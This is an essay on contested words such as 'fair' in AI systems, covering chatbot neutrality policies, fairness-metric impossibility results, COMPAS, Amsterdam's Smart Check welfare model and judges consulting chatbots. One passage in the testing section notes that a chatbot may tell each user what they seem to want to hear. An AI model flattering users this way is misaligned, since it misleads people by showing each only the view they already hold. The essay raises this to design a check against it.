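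Anthropic's later constitution, published in January 2026, relies less on short rules and more on explanation. It uses words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean, and leaves open whether everyday moral talk refers to anything fixed. Under the constitution, Claude should by default respond to divisive political questions with balanced information in neutral terms and keep its own opinions to itself, much as a mediator or civil servant would. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide for its models, they should similarly take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant positions fairly.

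Refusing to define "ethical" avoids writing one party's conception of it into the rules, and suits the disputes in this debate better than a definition would. But it leaves the difficult choices to the model, as the instruction to do what is good for humanity did. A balanced answer also depends on judging which positions are significant and which words are neutral. For example, saying that high earners "keep less of what they earned" favours Daniel.

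Attempts to check for balance face the same difficulty. OpenAI has proposed a test in which one model grades another's answers for political bias. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, the test's marking scheme relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. The grading model therefore has to apply one of those meanings too.

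### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for users to state which meaning they want, but models follow such instructions only partly. When Melis and colleagues told the Mistral model that attacks on someone's ideas or personality are not hate speech, its error rate fell from 35 to 23 per cent on misleading but harmless posts but rose from 21 to 29 per cent on hate speech in disguised spelling. On one collection of posts, Llama 3 did worse when given the collection's own definition of hate speech than when given none. Users also have to know that a word has rival meanings before they can choose one, and the admissions officer did not know this.

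A platform can instead divide a definition into parts. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech, partly because models often differ markedly in how they classify the same content. With a checklist, people who disagree about a verdict can see which item they disagree on. They still have to decide which items belong on the list and how many a post must meet to count as hate speech.

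He and colleagues recommend rewriting rules until different interpreters reach the same verdict, or telling every judge to use the same method of interpretation. Both approaches reduced disagreement, though some methods of interpretation worked for one rule and not for another. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites found no substantial change in meaning. Rewriting can change the meaning more when a rule contains a contested word. Replacing "every child must have a fair chance" with "every child must have a ticket in the draw" would produce far more consistent verdicts, but only because the revision adopts Ruth's conception of fairness. He and colleagues also warn that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's authors intended.

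Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another approach, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the policy's writers, who can decide the case and clarify the wording. This keeps people involved where the meaning is in doubt, but it requires several model runs per post and a good deal of staff time. If verdicts varied as often as they did among the five judges, then for 20 of the 56 rules people would have to review more than half of the cases. The system would also miss any case in which every paraphrase led the model to the same narrow reading.

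Developers could also train chatbots differently, rewarding a model for noticing that a question has several readings and for setting them out or asking which one the user means. An interface could show the readings side by side, with a control that switches between "best guess" and "show me alternatives". These seem the most promising remedies for contested words, because they show the admissions officer Daniel's reasons. But they also make answers longer and slower, and a parent who asks whether a film is appropriate for a six-year-old may not want to read four interpretations of "appropriate". A list can also make a fringe view look as respectable as a common one, and people can choose whichever reading suits them.

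Wright and colleagues found that giving models relevant web pages considerably increased the diversity of their claims. The benefit depends on which pages the models are given. The search was run in the United States, and American topics gained more diversity than those of many other countries. The benefit could also disappear if the web fills up with model-written text.

Keeping several meanings in view also has a political drawback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that vague language can hold a coalition together. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people who were angry about debt, housing, wages or political influence, and a precise version would have lost some of them. They present this as a reason not to let machines fix one meaning, but a machine that listed all four meanings could divide the coalition just as effectively. Whether that is a loss depends on what the vague phrase is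 for, since an admissions policy needs a definition and a march doesn't.

### A check that anyone can run

Ruth and Daniel can estimate how well a chatbot preserves the rival meanings of "fair" by asking it the same questions many times.

1. List the known conceptions of fair admission before asking anything. Ruth and Daniel should each add to the list, so that it does not reflect only one side.
2. Ask a neutral question, such as "What makes a way of filling school places fair?", about thirty times. Use a new conversation each time, with any memory feature switched off. A conception that appears in one answer in ten has a 35 per cent chance of being absent from ten answers, but only a 4 per cent chance of being absent from thirty.
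3. Ask again as a supporter of the lottery might, and then as an opponent might. Keep the three sets of answers separate.
4. Set a task that uses the word without asking about its meaning, such as ranking three admission schemes from most to least fair.
5. Repeat all this with models from different developers.
6. For each answer, record which conceptions it explains with a reason and which one its conclusion relies on. Count conceptions and ignore differences of wording.

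The separate sets matter because a chatbot may tell people what they seem to want to hear. If Ruth's questions produce only her conception and Daniel's produce only his, the combined total will include both, although each of them has seen only one. The ranking task matters because a model may list four conceptions when asked for a definition, but then rank every scheme by equal chances alone. The admissions officer, who asked only for a ranking, would then never see the rival conceptions.

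Wright and colleagues' formula can summarise the last column of the record. If 21 of 30 conclusions rely on equal chance and three each rely on desert, opportunity and need, the effective number of conceptions is about 2.6, although four appeared. There is no correct number, but the neighbours can compare the results for different models, or compare a model's result with that of thirty people asked the same question.

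Counting conceptions of fairness takes judgement. Daniel may regard equal chance and opportunity as one conception, while Ruth regards them as two. They can count separately and compare results. If their totals differ, they have found another disagreement about what "fair" means.

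## Choosing a definition of fairness for an automated decision

A chatbot can present several meanings of "fair", but a program that makes decisions has to apply one of them. Suppose the benefits office gives up its plan to search every claimant's bank account and buys a program instead. The program flags the claimants most likely to have undeclared savings, and staff search only their accounts. The government promises that the program will treat two groups of claimants fairly, and the supplier asks for a formula to test it against. The searches start in March, and Ruth and Daniel could still be arguing about fairness years later. Even if the government doesn't choose a definition, the program will flag some proportion of each group and make some proportion of mistakes, so it will meet some definitions of fairness and break others.

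### Three measures and the conceptions behind them

Daniel would probably choose predictive parity, which holds when flags are correct equally often in both groups. It rests on the idea that officials should treat people according to the evidence. If four in five flags are correct in each group, an official who opens a flagged file has the same reason for suspicion whichever group the person belongs to.

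Ruth wants the false positive rate, the proportion of people with no hidden savings whom the system flags, to be the same in both groups. She thinks honest claimants have an equal claim to be left alone, so it is unfair if one of them runs a greater risk of a search because other people in her group hide savings more often.

A third neighbour might want the program to flag equal shares of each group, which statisticians call statistical parity. She may think the burden of enforcement should fall evenly, or distrust the records that make one group look worse. Chouldechova (2017) defined all three measures formally in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She thought equal shares suited hiring and admissions but were hard to justify when predicting crime.

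A system can meet a measure of fairness and still be unfair. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, imagine a system that assesses men and accepts 80 per cent of them, but gives every woman a random 80 per cent chance of acceptance. It accepts equal shares of men and women but considers nothing about the women. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that such measures work better as tests for particular kinds of unfairness than as sufficient conditions for fairness.

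### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that each group has 100 claimants, and that a "true risk" is someone who really has undeclared savings.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Correct flags as a share of all flags | 80% | 80% |
| True risks missed | 20% | 20% |
| Innocent people flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |
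| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

In both groups, 80 per cent of flags are correct, as Daniel wanted. The program also misses the same proportion of true risks in each group. But an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to face a search as an innocent person in group B.

This is not a flaw in the program, because Chouldechova showed that four quantities are mathematically linked in any group: the proportion of people who are true risks (p), the proportion of flags that are correct (PPV, positive predictive value), the proportion of true risks missed (FNR, false negative rate) and the proportion of innocent people flagged (FPR, false positive rate).

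FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

One can derive the equation by counting.

1. A group of N people contains pN true risks. The program misses some of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 80 per cent of flags are right, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two gives the number of wrong flags.
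4. The group has (1 − p)N innocent people, and dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate.

For group A the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. For group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. The groups differ only in the first term, the ratio of true risks to innocent people. Group A has more true risks, so the program flags more people there and makes more mistakes, and the people it wrongly flags come from a smaller pool of innocent people.

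The supplier could try to satisfy Ruth as well, but every way of doing so has a drawback. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of flags right, but by the equation the program would then miss 80 per cent of group A's true risks. Or it could flag 12 more innocent people in group B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20 per cent, but only half of group B's flags would be right, and nobody in group A would be better off. If it flagged 35 people in each group to satisfy the third neighbour, at least 15 of those in group B would be innocent, because the group has only 20 true risks. Even a program that made perfect predictions would have to ignore some of them to flag equal shares of both groups.

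The conflict between Ruth and Daniel disappears if both groups have the same proportion of true risks, or if the program never flags anyone wrongly, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions for systems that give each person a probability instead of a flag.

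- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent turn out to be true risks, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: true risks get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: innocent people get the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction, or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same proportion of true risks. A system that nearly meets all three must be close to one of those two cases. Equal base rates do not guarantee a useful system, because the simplest way to meet the conditions is then to give everybody the same score, which would not help the office choose whom to search. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the program with a committee of officials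 would not avoid it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Both results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for black and white defendants. Mulligan and colleagues point out that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the program performed.

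In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Predictive parity therefore made some difference in error rates inevitable, though not this particular one. If COMPAS had also missed reoffenders equally often in both groups, the equation implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher partly because COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often.

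The proof shows that no one can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, but not which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend any, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Daniel can accept the proof and regard unequal false positive rates as an unfortunate result of unequal base rates rather than an injustice, while Ruth can accept it and object that predictive parity does too much harm to innocent people. The proof does not make either of them inconsistent, and neither did Bench-Capon's program when it showed that they ranked desert and opportunity differently.

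The theorem would show that fairness is impossible, as some people conclude, only if fairness required satisfying all the measures together. The theorem is itself a reason to doubt that it does. The father in Dworkin's example could still tell his children to be fair after learning that two of his instances of fair treatment cannot both be right.

The proof also takes the base rates as given, although they may themselves be in dispute. Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. If the police watch one group more closely, its base rate will look higher even if its members commit no more crimes. The benefits office could have the same problem. If its investigators have rarely looked at group B, some of the 80 people counted as innocent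 in the table may have escaped notice.

All three measures also assume that a system will flag people. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) ask how COMPAS might be redesigned under six conceptions of justice. If justice is whatever results from free exchange, the program would put a price on liberty, much as American bail already does, instead of predicting crimes. If justice means meeting people's needs, the design would start from what detention takes away, such as a job, a home and daily contact with family. Comparing error rates would not capture either of these views of fairness.

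### Whether formal work clarifies the debate or replaces it

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues complain that "Rhetoric too often substitutes for careful analysis." They distinguish at least six kinds of fairness and examine how these conflict with one another and with accuracy. The COMPAS dispute supports their complaint. Before the proofs that equal error rates and equally reliable scores conflict, a reasonable person could have demanded both. Anyone who knows the result has to say which matters more and why, and that is progress in an argument about what fairness means.

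Jacobs and Wallach worry about who gets to take part in debates about fairness. They distinguish a construct, such as fairness or teaching ability, from the measurement that stands in for it. People may disagree about how best to measure one conception of fairness, which is partly a technical question, or about which conception to measure, which is a question of values. They think debates about fair algorithms have mostly been about values but conducted as if they were technical. When experts use formulas to argue about values, the people the system will affect cannot easily follow or object.

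Defining fairness for individuals instead of groups raises the same problem. One popular definition requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but somebody has to decide which similarities count. Jacobs and Wallach cite one proposal that assumes society will agree on a measure of similarity, and another that assumes a program can determine people's true quality from their data. Ruth and Daniel's argument about desert is largely about what makes two people similar.

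Jacobs and Wallach accept mathematical measures of fairness, but want anyone who proposes one to state which conception of fairness it is supposed to capture. Mulligan and colleagues also decline to recommend a definition. They offer a list of questions meant to keep disagreement visible, such as what fairness is for, whom it protects, and where the system begins and ends. Asking where the system begins and ends can raise options that people comparing error rates may never think of. For example, courts hold some defendants before trial for fear that they will not turn up, and a text message reminding them of the date might do more good than a fairer score.

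*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) is mainly about safety, but its argument applies here. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and a system could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on any standard. More data can reduce uncertainty, but indeterminacy calls for deliberation among the people affected. Dissent is useful because it shows developers that the current specification is wrong for somebody. Dworkin would object that a lack of agreement does not prove that there is no right answer, but the paper's argument hardly depends on there being no right answer. Even if one conception of fairness is right, the supplier cannot find it by collecting more bank records.

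Sometimes a legislature or a court has already debated part of the question. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare the usual measures of fairness with European discrimination law. The European Court of Justice has judged cases by standards that depend heavily on context, which makes it hard to turn the law into a single test. Wachter and colleagues still propose a statistic that lawyers and companies could both use, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people a system turns down with its share of those it accepts, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. Somebody still has to decide which respects are relevant. A difference between two groups may vanish when applicants with similar incomes are compared, but it may still be evidence of discrimination if income is not relevant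 to the decision.

In a later paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions, not just treating people alike within them. They conclude that this aim favours some measures of fairness over others, and they provide a checklist for choosing among them. If they are right, a supplier in Europe is not free to pick whichever definition its program already meets.

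So the formal work does not by itself replace the debate. Ruth and Daniel could use the table above to see exactly what they disagree about, and a chatbot could explain it to them or recalculate it for other numbers. The danger is that when someone has to choose a row of the table, the people who understand it will choose for everyone else.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to choose a good definition of fairness. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper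 *Trouw* examined the project and published their findings in 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations.

The program learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Even so, the original version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, and which group it treated worse depended on the measure.

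| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The program was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure, which is predictive parity stated in reverse, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation, so the measures were bound to conflict.

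City officials chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share". They reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the second measure because they thought it concerned the program's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a defensible reason, and the city gave it openly to the journalists. But the city's measure, the false positive share, does not quite express Ruth's conception. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides it by only the innocent people. Suppose one group has 10 innocent people and 90 who deserve investigation, and another has 90 innocent people and 10 who deserve investigation. If the program wrongly flags 10 people in each group, the false positive shares are equal,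 but it has flagged every innocent person in the first group and only one in nine in the second. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants did about 30 per cent worse than Dutch applicants on the false positive share, but about 70 per cent worse on the false positive rate.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for the other cases. The gap on the city's measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably. Full-time parents, whom the program had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did worse than before.

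Lighthouse Reports describe this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. The theorem rules out meeting all the measures at once, but a program can still improve on one without losing on another. If the program in the two-group example made half as many mistakes of each kind, 90 per cent of its flags would be right in both groups, and the false positive rates would fall to 10 and 2.5 per cent. The gap that troubles Ruth would halve without making Daniel worse off. Better predictions can therefore ease the conflict, although Amsterdam did not achieve them.

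In 2023 the city ran the adjusted program on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The program was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was now 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Some of the difference may be due to chance in a trial of this size, but the team could not confidently say that the program did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the trial. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

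The theorem explains why the city had to choose one measure of fairness, but not why the program failed to meet that measure on new applicants. A program can meet one chosen measure, and this one did on the earlier data.

Most of the people who objected opposed the program itself or the way the city decided on it, rather than its measure of fairness. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. At the committee's request, officials dropped some of the data they had planned to use, including age, but the committee still wanted no such program. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city,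 argued that a program could treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that officials should not judge people by predictions based on other people's pasts. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project in the month the trial was due to begin. She felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it, and that there had been no political debate about questions such as "What is bias?"

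Her complaint fits what Jacobs and Wallach feared. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of the algorithms that Dutch authorities use, the city wrote that the program "treats different groups more equally than it does now", meaning more equally than caseworkers did. The city did not name the measure behind this claim or mention that other measures could give a different answer, so an applicant who read the entry would not have known that the choice of measure was open to dispute.

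Stopping the program also left open the question of what fairness required. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision a bit difficult because the old process had biases too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' biases. Caseworkers also apply some idea of fairness when they decide whom to investigate, but nobody had asked them to write it down. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

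## Deciding how much normative judgement to hand over

Amsterdam handed the choice of whom to investigate back to its caseworkers. Some judges, by contrast, have begun to hand over a little of their judgement by asking chatbots what the words in laws and contracts mean. Courts routinely decide what disputed words mean and publish their reasons, so a machine's contribution is easier to see there than in a welfare office.

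### Asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, concerned a landscaper who wanted his insurer to defend him after someone was injured on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The two sides argued over whether the work was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT replied that it could.

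Newsom gave several reasons for taking such answers seriously. Models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, whereas a dictionary reflects the choices of a few editors. Anyone can repeat the query, and a chatbot can interpret a whole phrase in context. He also warned that chatbots make things up and poorly reflect the speech of people who write little online, and that a lawyer could try one wording after another until she gets the answer she wants. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes him proposing only that models might provide "additional datapoints" to use alongside dictionaries and the established rules of interpretation.

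The landscaper lost because he had denied on his insurance application that he built any recreational or playground equipment, not because of the chatbot's answer (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). Newsom described his experiment in a separate, non-binding opinion, so the title of EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) slightly overstates ChatGPT's role.

A few months later the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*, about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. This time Newsom put the same question ten times to each of three chatbots. The answers varied in wording but agreed that the phrase involved using bodily force or a device to limit someone's movement. According to Taylor English's *Remedial Language Arts*, Newsom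 saw the variation as a feature of the models, because developers design them to be somewhat creative. He also thought that people's answers would vary in much the same way. Again the chatbots' answers did not affect the outcome, because precedent required the court to treat the robber's actions as restraint.

Some judges have cited ChatGPT in their opinions. In 2025, a judge on the District of Columbia's appeals court, dissenting in an animal cruelty case, asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for over an hour on a very hot day harms the dog. He used the answer as evidence of common knowledge. In Colombia, a judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The country's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in 2024 because the judge had reached his own view first, but warned that a machine may not replace a judge's reasoning. Official guidance advises judges in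 England and Wales against using chatbots for legal analysis, and interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI.

Newsom's thirty answers agreed on the main point, but he asked a fairly easy question in a single form. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), took 500 harder questions from real cases and asked each one repeatedly, with the models' randomness turned down as far as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about which side should win on roughly one question in ten, GPT-4o on about four in ten and Gemini 1.5 on about half. Jonathan Choi reported in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that small changes of wording also altered models' verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues, in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), found that changing a question's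 format did too, and that the models' answers matched people's only weakly or moderately. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may be steadier. But even a model that always gave the same answer to the same question could answer differently depending on whether the insurer or the landscaper worded it.

### Words that usage cannot settle

Evidence of how people use the word "landscaping" is almost enough to settle what it means in the insurance policy. The insurer wrote the policy in ordinary English, and a court wants to know what an ordinary reader would take it to cover. If almost everyone calls fitting a trampoline landscaping, it counts as landscaping under the policy.

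The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Even if a model accurately predicted that most people would not call twenty years of solitary confinement cruel, that would not settle whether it is cruel, any more than a survey of how people use "just" would settle the neighbours' dispute. Public opinion does have some legal weight, because since *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court has often read the phrase in the light of "evolving standards of decency", and has looked for those standards partly in state laws and jury sentences. But a count of state laws measures public opinion better than a chatbot does, and the court has usually added its own judgement. The leading opinion in *Trop* also traced the ban on cruel punishments to human dignity, and looking up how people use "dignity" would not settle what it requires either.

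In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden tested models on constitutional questions, using recent Supreme Court cases on abortion and on race in university admissions. The models' answers depended heavily on which theory of interpretation the prompt named and on whether the researchers replied with counterarguments. A judge who asks a model what "cruel" means must therefore first decide how to read a constitution, which is much of what judges disagree about.

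Words do not divide neatly into these two kinds. "Physically restrained" looks like plain description, but it affects how long someone spends in prison. A judge who thinks robbers deserve more punishment for terrifying people has a reason to read the phrase broadly, regardless of what thirty chatbot answers agree on. The dissenting judge in the dog case was more careful than he might seem, because he asked whether the heat would harm the dog, not whether leaving it there was cruel.

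### What delegation would gain

The best argument for handing more normative judgement to machines is that people exercise it so inconsistently. In a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami had an 88 per cent chance of success before one judge and a 5 per cent chance before another. A program that treated similar cases alike would at least remove that disparity. It would also be cheaper and faster. Speed matters to justice because a claimant who waits a year for a hearing about hardship may lose her home before she wins.

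Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, discusses a program by Aletras and colleagues that seemed to bring automated judging closer. It predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79 per cent, using clusters of words in the court's judgments. However, the court had written those judgments after deciding the cases, and a prediction that an applicant will win is not a reason to find for her. Lucy thinks that people who want to automate hard cases, whom he calls technological evangelists, would replace adjudication with something else rather than improve it. His view is convincing for appeal courts, which exist largely to exercise judgement where the law does not settle the case, but less convincing for an office with ten thousand routine claims, most of which depend on dates and sums.

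The value of consistency also depends on which judgements a machine repeats. Ruth would not think it progress if every office in the country applied Daniel's conception of fairness without exception. When two asylum judges disagree, everyone can at least see that there is something to argue about.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without further thought. Eleanor may now know this, but she does not understand why it is wrong. According to Hills, if she understood, she could explain the reasons in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case with slightly different reasons.

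Sarah McGrath pointed out that people routinely defer to experts about tax law or the weather, yet it seems odd to believe that something is unjust purely because somebody else says so. Part of her explanation is that we can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but have no independent way to check a moral expert's verdicts. We face the same difficulty with a chatbot's verdicts on justice.

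Moral deference is not always a failing, though. Paulina Sliwa has argued that it is often sensible to ask a friend what to do, for example when one has a personal interest in the answer. An official who suspects she is harsher on young men might do better to trust a second opinion than her own. Leah, a benefits claimant, presumably cares more about getting the right decision than about whether the official understood it.

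But an official's understanding also helps Leah. She may want to know why she lost, and her circumstances may include something that nobody considered when writing the rules. An official who has only a verdict can't explain the decision or take those circumstances into account. This counts against a chatbot that returns "undue" or "not undue", but much less against one that gives reasons for the official to weigh. Still, officials can get into the habit of simply accepting the verdict with either kind of chatbot, because reading the last line of a page of reasons is much quicker than weighing them.

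### Owing someone a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka objects to delegation even if a machine always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She is concerned with judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the person in front of them.

1. Respect for people's dignity includes what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone can claim simply as a moral agent.
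2. When a decision could change someone's life, recognition respect requires an agent who endorses it for that person and appreciates what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. A machine cannot bear that weight, and an official who merely reports its output does not.
4. So delegating such a decision fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

She adds that delegation harms the people who delegate, because those who stop making hard decisions gradually lose the ability to make them and the sense that they are responsible for their society.

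The second premise is attractive when the decision is a life sentence, but it is harder to apply to an office where each official handles dozens of files a day and cannot feel the weight of many of them. Susienka could fairly reply that the office should hire more officials. But dignity is also contested, and some people would understand it differently. In 1998 the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff observed that conditional benefits can demand "shameful revelation", as when someone must convince an official that she has no talent anybody will pay for. A person in that position may prefer a form and a machine to a human being who appreciates what the decision will mean for her. Giving claimants a right to a human decision, which they could waive, would respect both views. Susienka wants public deliberation to determine which decisions such a right should cover.

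Her argument also relies on the claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities, which is too strong. A doctor who knows that nine in ten people with certain symptoms recover knows something relevant to a patient who has them. A fairer objection is that the doctor should not rely on that figure alone if the patient has more to tell her.

Survey evidence suggests that people want both consistency and empathy. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, asked 793 Swiss university students about an AI that decides, without any human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injury. The descriptions varied independently in whether the AI always gave the same decision on the same events and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. The students rated how acceptable each arrangement was on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 3,007 ratings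 in total. Consistency raised the ratings by an average of 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. Empathy made nearly twice as much difference to students who put a high value on their relations with other people as to those who put a low value on them.

Empathy mattered more to the students than consistency, which is what advocates of AI judges usually promise. But both features together shifted opinion by only about 0.7 of a point, the study had no human judge for comparison, and the students were rating an empathetic machine that does not exist. A company could also raise such ratings by making a program write sympathetic sentences, but this would give the accused nothing that Susienka thinks he is owed.

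### Keeping room to contest a rule

When a court interprets "undue hardship", the next claimant's lawyer can argue that it got the phrase wrong. If software applies one reading to every claim, nobody may get the chance to argue. A post from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, develops this worry from the work of Sylvie Delacroix and Laurence Diver. Delacroix fears that automated systems give people "normative holidays", during which their ability to interpret rules wastes away. Diver notes that people can only obey a rule in software, because it takes effect without anyone having to read it. An ambulance driver can decide that a "no entry" sign is not meant for her, but a locked barrier would stop her whatever she decided.

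The post's example is SyRI, a system that the Dutch government adopted in 2014 to identify people at risk of breaking social security rules. People could not find out why SyRI had flagged them, and some would not have known they had been flagged, so they could not dispute it. A Dutch court later ruled the system unlawful.

Secrecy caused most of the harm in that case, and a human investigator can keep secrets too. An office could publish the interpretation of "undue hardship" that its software applies, whereas most caseworkers don't publish theirs, and a chatbot could help a claimant draft her appeal. Automation can therefore make a rule easier to contest. Delacroix's point about skill is harder to answer. If nobody in the office has decided a hardship claim for five years, nobody there is well placed to notice that the software's interpretation has stopped making sense.

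### Proposals for dividing the work

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about values. Even someone who found the true moral theory could not convince everybody of it, so building it into a powerful machine would impose it on those who remained unconvinced. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. People might find principles, such as human rights, that they can all accept for different reasons. They might ask which principles they would choose if they did not know their place in society, or they might vote.

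Gabriel (2022) adds in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that whoever deploys AI in institutions such as courts and welfare offices must justify it in terms that citizens with different values could accept, because these institutions shape people's lives so deeply. A private organisation's own goals are not enough. Developers and deployers must also test the system beforehand and explain in non-technical language how it performs. Current training methods seem to fall short of this. According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, Schuster and Kilov concluded that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on written principles all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy.

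Gabriel's approach deals better with who may choose a principle than with what the principle means. Ruth and Daniel could both vote in a fair election for a law against "undue hardship" and still understand that phrase differently, just as the residents did with "a fair chance". Gabriel is aware that agreed principles can hide such disagreement.

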